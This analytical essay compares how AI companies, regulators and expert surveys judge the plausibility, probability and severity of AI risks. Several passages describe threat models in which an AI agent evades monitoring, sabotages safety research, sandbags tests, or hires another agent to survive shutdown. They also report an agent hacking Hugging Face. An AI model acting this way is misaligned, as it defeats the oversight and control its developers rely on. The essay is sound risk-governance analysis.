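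OpenAI tests its major new models for the capabilities it tracks, which are hacking, AI self-improvement, and helping people make biological or chemical weapons. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these, the company promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it promises safeguards during development too.

The plausibility criterion excludes very little, because it sets no minimum likelihood. A pathway with ten steps, each with a 10% chance given the earlier ones, has a one in ten billion chance of leading to harm, but it still counts as a causal pathway. A risk can qualify even when the last steps are unspecified. For example, OpenAI calls self-improvement a "distinct plausible" risk while describing its consequences as "hard-to-predict". The research team's subcontracting threat, in which an agent hires another company's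 agent to continue its work after a shutdown, would easily meet the criterion.

Asking for a pathway to harm is useful because safeguards can target its steps. A team that had only a probability of the harm would not know which step to block. Before releasing a model that needs safeguards, OpenAI lists the plausible ways the harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, and decides how to measure whether they work.

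### Plausible threats that nobody can measure

The requirement that a risk be measurable excludes more capabilities. OpenAI keeps a second list of "Research Categories", capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking. The five categories are working for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and copying itself independently, undermining safeguards, and helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests for these. It requires some extra precautions against models working for long periods without human direction or undermining safeguards, but only if a model has already reached a High or Critical level in a tracked category.

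The team's sabotage threat falls on this second list. OpenAI's description of undermining safeguards includes a model that plants weaknesses in the code of its own safeguards, much like the agent that hides errors in safety research. Subcontracting would probably fall under independent survival, which includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. OpenAI says the threat models for independent survival are not yet mature enough for tracking, though the harm they describe is arguably clearer than the harm from self-improvement. Self-improvement is easier to measure because OpenAI can compare the pace of its research with 2024. One sign of the Critical level is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

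OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to its second, and gives two kinds of reasons. Making a nuclear weapon requires material and equipment that are very hard to get, which is a reason to think AI-assisted nuclear attacks are unlikely. Researchers also cannot fully study the danger without classified information. This keeps OpenAI from testing for it properly, but it isn't evidence about how likely an attack is.

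A good argument for requiring measurability is that a company that promises to stop when a model reaches a certain ability has to be able to tell when that happens, or nobody can hold it to the promise. But the requirement also means that the main list partly reflects which threats are easy to test. As with Uuk and colleagues' grades, a threat can rate poorly because nobody can study it safely.

Events in the summer of 2026 show both the value and the limits of the list. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires such monitoring for its more capable models, which uses computing power equal to roughly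 20% of that being monitored. OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than its existing framework and would revise the framework.

The list alone does not explain the late response, because hacking was already a tracked category. In 2025, OpenAI had warned that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the systems that contain and monitor it. The company had identified this pathway more than a year earlier, but it greatly increased its effort only after an incident and early evidence about its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

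OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it thought the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions across society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing. The framework's first version described a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could surely cause severe harm, and OpenAI tracks other capabilities because of what future models might do. The objection therefore seems right about the highest level of persuasion, even if current models are far below it.

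OpenAI's framework uses plausibility to screen threats, but not to rank or weight them. When OpenAI does rank threats, it mostly goes by severity. It tests for biological weapons before chemical ones because they could be more severe, and prioritizes research on nuclear risks over radiological ones for the same reason. Ranking by severity is risky because, as the Shuttle's managers discovered, the worst possible outcome is a poor guide to which danger most needs attention.

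### Plausible enough to simulate

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, and OpenAI based its five criteria partly on it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 revision, has four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta includes measurability in plausibility instead of listing it separately. A risk counts as plausible only if someone can identify a causal pathway and define at least one threat scenario on it that Meta can simulate.

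Calling a threat implausible because it can't be simulated is misleading. The lack of a simulation doesn't make the threat less likely, and a manager who hears that it failed the plausibility test may think experts have dismissed it. OpenAI has separate criteria for plausibility and measurability, so a manager can at least see when a threat failed because nobody could measure it.

Meta lessens the problem by listing threats that it left out but considers worth investigating. One is AI that controls physical machines, such as a swarm of drones that attacks people. Meta describes a possible test in which a model would have to fly a drone in a simple simulation from down the street into a house and land it on a particular piece of furniture. Another threat is that people who come to depend on AI systems will lose the skill to supervise them, until stepping in is no longer feasible. This is very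 close to the team's third threat, the gradual handover of decisions to AI.

| Threat | OpenAI (2025) | Meta (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a pathogen with AI's help | On the main list | On the main list |
| An agent disables its monitoring and sabotages research | For further research | On the main list, as loss of the ability to monitor AI |
| An agent hires a replacement before a shutdown | Probably for further research | Probably for further research |
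| People gradually hand over control | Not listed | For further research |
| Someone makes a nuclear weapon with AI's help | For further research | For further research |

The two companies' lists differ most on sabotage. Meta found that many routes to losing control of AI involve the failure of the same few protections. It tests whether a model could defeat two of them, the ability to evaluate models before release and to monitor them afterwards. Meta therefore doesn't have to list every catastrophe that could follow or judge the plausibility of each route. Ten unlikely ways for an agent to cause harm might each fail a plausibility test, but Meta can count them together if they all require the agent to evade monitoring.

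The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes common practice among the Forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its version of the criterion is a "credible pathway to extreme harm". The Forum says that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that some catastrophes would be bad enough to justify including improbable scenarios. It also warns developers against "becoming overly speculative", but does not say how they can tell when they have gone too far. Two companies could therefore apply this criterion to subcontracting and reach opposite answers without either misreading it.

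The Forum also discusses what a company should compare its model with. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline. If a company instead counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors already offer, five similar models released one after another could each seem to add almost nothing, though together they make an attack much easier. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It admits that a fixed baseline could also hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead. Whether a threat counts as new therefore depends on the baseline the company chose, however plausible the threat is.

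### A duty to estimate probability

European regulators ask AI developers for a probability estimate as well as a pathway to harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. Measure 3.4 reads: "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk."

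This clearly requires companies to estimate probability, but the Code allows them to do so in words. Its examples are a single score, such as "moderate" or "critical", and a grid entry, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". A single score combines probability and severity, so a company could use "moderate" for both a remote chance of a million deaths and a likely harm to a few dozen people. Numerical ranges are also acceptable, and would be much more useful to a regulator comparing two companies' reports.

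According to CSET, Lohn's research centre, companies first test their models and work out how each scenario might unfold, then use the findings to estimate probability and severity. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, however, they usually set tiers based on what a model can do, and they *may* also build risk estimates into those tiers. Companies must take the findings of their analysis into account, but the Code does not specify how much a high or low probability should change the decision.

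Companies also have little say in the first round of screening. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can't drop one of these even if it finds the threat far-fetched. It must also look for other risks, but it has more discretion there. Fixing the list leaves less of the screening to companies, which would benefit from a short list, but the list needs updating as AI changes. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviews about every two years, which seems slow given how much models changed between 2025 and late 2026.

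The forecasts in the Code that are easiest to check are about capabilities. For each risk that has tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Regulators can later compare these forecasts with what happened, which they can't do for the probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

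### What OpenAI estimates

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in Europe and California. In it, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. The company is still early in working out how to assess harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand.

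OpenAI does not give probabilities in this document. It defines three tiers of model capability for each of the three groups. A model in the second tier for weapons, for example, gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. That help affects how likely an attack is to succeed, but the probability of harm also depends on how many people try and what other obstacles they face. Two models in the same tier could carry very different risks if one is available to anyone and the other only to vetted laboratories.

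The document has no tiers for manipulation, though signatories to the Code are supposed to define measurable tiers for all four risks on its fixed list. OpenAI may well be right that pre-release tests provide little evidence about an influence campaign that unfolds over months. But manipulation has now been left out twice, first because OpenAI judged it not severe enough for the Preparedness Framework and then because nobody had a good way to assess it.

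The same document covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", a phrase from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than that of the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars.

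Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" specifies a probability. Subcontracting is foreseeable in the sense that the team has foreseen it, but a lawyer could argue that a risk is foreseeable only if there is some evidence that it might happen. "Material" presumably rules out trivial risks, but it doesn't settle whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic is trivial. The standard works as a screen, probably a stricter one than requiring a causal pathway. Because it refers to a single incident, it also fits poorly with a gradual handover of control, which might do great damage without any one event that a regulator could point to.

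### When a company cannot rule something out

Once a threat is on the list, some companies judge plausibility differently, by whether they can rule out that a model has the relevant capability. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Meta likewise treats a model as able to evade monitoring unless the company can rule that out with reasonable confidence.

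These rules depend on how little evidence there is *against* a danger, much like Plausibility in Dempster-Shafer theory. Suppose tests of a new model assign 0.1 to evidence for the claim that it can evade monitoring, 0.3 to evidence against it, and 0.6 to the unknown. Belief is 0.1, but Plausibility is 0.7, so a company following such a rule would add safeguards. Better tests might then raise the evidence against the claim to 0.95 and allow the company to relax them. The company therefore has a reason to pay for good tests, which it would not have if it needed proof of danger before acting.

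A company can use the Plausibility rule to decide whether one model needs one set of safeguards without comparing unrelated threats. The rule would work less well for choosing among threats, because it would favour the least-studied ones. Its main drawback is false alarms. These may become more common as models get better at recognising tests, which would make it harder to show that a model doesn't need the safeguards.

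Meta treats ignorance about threats in opposite ways at different stages. It leaves a threat off its main list if the tests for it are too immature. But it says a model can count as a critical risk if it brings new catastrophic dangers whose likelihood or severity nobody can bound. The second rule seems more cautious, though it may rarely help with threats left off the list, since nobody routinely tests models for them.

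### Asking 272 experts

None of these frameworks establishes whether the pathogen deserves more effort than sabotage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to compare 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They used a three-round Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

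For each of two scenarios, experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in the five years to late 2030. In "business as usual", governments and organizations continue existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

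Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These four had the highest average severity, with false information in fifth place:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
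| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |

The team could reasonably conclude that the top four risks are all serious, but not that one of them should come first. Three tie on severity, the fourth is 0.02 behind, and all four intervals overlap. The first and third risks also overlap in content, because an AI model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both descriptions.

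The averages also treat the steps between severity levels as equal, though a "substantial" harm involves up to 99 casualties, a "severe" one can kill up to a million people, and a catastrophic one kills more. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a severe harm that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 70% chance of catastrophe and otherwise does negligible harm. Their average severities are 4.0 and 3.8, so the first ranks higher, even though the second would kill at least 700,000 people on average. The probabilities of catastrophe are a better basis for comparison because they avoid this mistake.

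Even these probabilities combine very different events. A $100 billion loss and a million deaths both count as catastrophic, but it is much easier to imagine AI causing the loss within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, that the levels may not be equivalent, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as tested forecasts, and this caveat matters because such beliefs are unreliable.

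The figures may also be too high for the same reason as the Tel Aviv physicians' estimates. Each risk is named and described, while the alternative is only that it doesn't cause a catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. They are not independent, so the total could be far lower, but it can't be below 21.5%, the chance for the highest single risk. An expert who found either total absurdly high would have to lower some of the individual estimates. Asking experts for the total as well would be an easy check.

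MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, argues that most established risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely true of a measured 10%. When the figure is an average of expert opinions, the argument is strongest where the exact number doesn't matter, as with a million deaths, since even a 1% chance of that would be intolerable in most industries.

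### The effect of precautions

The study's second scenario may be more useful for choosing a project, because a project's value depends on how much risk it removes. With pragmatic precautions, every risk still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five stayed above 10%. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last two were not among the five most severe risks under business as usual.

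The probability assigned to competition between developers or states is no longer above 10%, so precautions lowered it by between 6.6 and 11.6 percentage points. The probability assigned to dangerous capabilities stayed above 10%, so it fell by less than 11.5 points. Competition could therefore be the better target even though it started with a lower probability. The scenario doesn't include the cost of precautions for each risk, so neither figure gives the reduction in probability per dollar.

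Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk management standard that recommends allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. This approach can waste effort on large risks that nobody knows how to reduce.

Earlier researchers had sorted 1,725 documented risks into the 24 groups. The study's experts then judged probability and severity directly, without assessing plausibility separately. Their answers give a rough ranking, but they would support weights only if someone could translate the five levels into actual losses and estimate what each precaution costs.

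### Taking one threat apart

To build a quantitative risk model, analysts break a threat into parts, estimate each one and combine the estimates. For its pathogen threat, the research team could estimate how many groups attempt an attack each year, how likely each is to get through every stage, and how many people would die.

Suppose an attack has five stages, and a group without AI has chances of 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 20% of completing them, each given that it completed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all five is 1 in 10,000. If an AI model raises the third chance to 25% and the fourth to 20%, but doesn't help with the others, the overall chance rises to 5 in 10,000. The model might also lead more groups to try. Suppose also that a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, removes 80% of the increase in a group's chance of success.

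| | No AI | AI without the safeguard | AI with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Expected successes per year | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.0054 |
| Deaths if one succeeds | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 15,000 | 5,400 |

The safeguard prevents an expected 9,600 deaths a year, and the team needs figures like this to compare projects. OpenAI already tests AI models on five stages of making a biological weapon. Results like those could inform the estimates for each stage, but no test of an AI model can show how many groups will try to make a weapon.

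All these inputs are guesses, and their errors multiply. The middle column uses seven inputs: the number of groups, the five stages and the number of deaths. If each is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about six. If all the errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 128. Analysts usually handle this by calculating the result thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a range each time, and reporting the spread of results. The spread is only as reliable as the ranges and the assumptions about how the errors are related.

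The safeguard removes 64% of the risk regardless of how many groups attempt an attack or how many people an attack would kill. The team therefore needs fewer inputs to compare two safeguards against the pathogen than to compare the pathogen with sabotage, and could make the first comparison with more confidence. This is consistent with the Lewis review's advice about nuclear reactors.

The method works less well for sabotage by an AI agent. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year. If each task has a one in a billion chance of successful sabotage, the yearly risk is about 1%. If the chance is one in 10 million, the risk is 63%. No realistic number of tests could distinguish these two rates. The 63% figure assumes that tasks are independent, but copies of the same model share the same tendencies. The model might sabotage nothing for years, then sabotage many tasks at once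 after an update.

A gradual handover of control is harder still, because there are no separate attempts to count and nobody can say at which step it becomes irreversible. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even when developers have numbers for AI risk, these often come from experts rather than past failures. As Jackson and colleagues argued, nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. A model like the one in the table doesn't account for routes that were left out of it or for attackers' ability to switch routes.

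People still use plausibility judgments to decide which threats and routes to model. They then rank them by probability and severity, which they could in principle also use to weight them.

### Putting a price on an imagined event

Estimating the loss from an imagined event is often easier than estimating its probability. An insurer can work out what a flood would cost by adding up the value of the buildings in its path, without knowing when a flood will come. Similarly, a team assessing AI risks could write a scenario in which an agent shuts down a large cloud computing provider for a week, and ask insurers what their customers would lose.

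Suppose a team estimates that an event would cause $50 billion in losses, and a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of the event. The safeguard is worth its cost if the event has at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening without the safeguard. The team still has to judge whether the probability is above or below that threshold, but members who put it at 1% and at 20% would agree to buy the safeguard.

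In this approach, analysts use plausibility to choose which scenarios to price, and the loss estimates don't indicate how likely those scenarios are. Threats should therefore not be ranked by estimated loss alone, because the most expensive scenario would always come first, however unlikely it was. The approach also suits some losses better than others, since insurers can estimate the cost of a week without cloud services but not the cost of people losing control over their own government.

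### Preparing abilities instead of ranking threats

A government could try to avoid ranking threats by using *capability-based planning*, a method best known from defence. Planners imagine a wide range of situations, work out what they would need to be able to do in each, and invest in abilities that would help in many of them. "Capability" here refers to what the government can do, rather than to the abilities of an AI model.

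Applied to the research team's threats, the result might look like this:

| Ability | Pathogen | Sabotage | Subcontracting | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff who can test AI models | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| Authority to order a model's withdrawal | Helps | Helps | Helps only if it covers the second agent | Helps only early on |
| Ways to run essential services without AI | No | Helps a little | Helps | Helps |
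| Spare hospital beds | Helps | No | No | No |

A government could start hiring people to test models without deciding which of the four threats is most likely. It would also be better prepared for a threat nobody had imagined, since many AI emergencies would require people who understand the model involved. Meta's focus on evaluation and monitoring reflects similar reasoning. Plausibility is used here to screen scenarios, and the bar can be low because the aim is to cover a wide range.

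Probability matters again when the budget can't cover every measure. If a pandemic is by far the largest danger, hospital beds could be the best purchase, even though someone counting threats might rank them last because they help with only one. The count also depends on how the planners write the scenarios. If they split the pathogen into five versions, beds would help in five scenarios out of eight. Ranking measures by this count repeats the mistake of treating the 40 climate scenarios as equally likely.

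Capability-based planning shows the flaw in a *likelihood floor*, a rule that excludes a scenario from an official list of risks if its probability is too low. Governments use national risk registers to help decide which emergencies to prepare for. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the UK's register classifies an event as catastrophic if it would kill more than 1,000 people or cause tens of billions of pounds of damage. Suppose a similar register excluded events with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. It would include an event with a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people, which has an expected loss of 10 deaths a year, but exclude one with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a million, which has an expected loss of 500.

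The floor can also lead a government to overlook an ability it would need in many unlikely emergencies. If 12 separate AI emergencies each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in a given year, none would be included in the register. But if they were independent and all required the government to take a model offline within hours, the chance of needing that ability that year would be about 0.6%, six times the floor. A government that wants a floor should apply it to the chance that it will need each ability, and set it lower where more people would die if it were unprepared.
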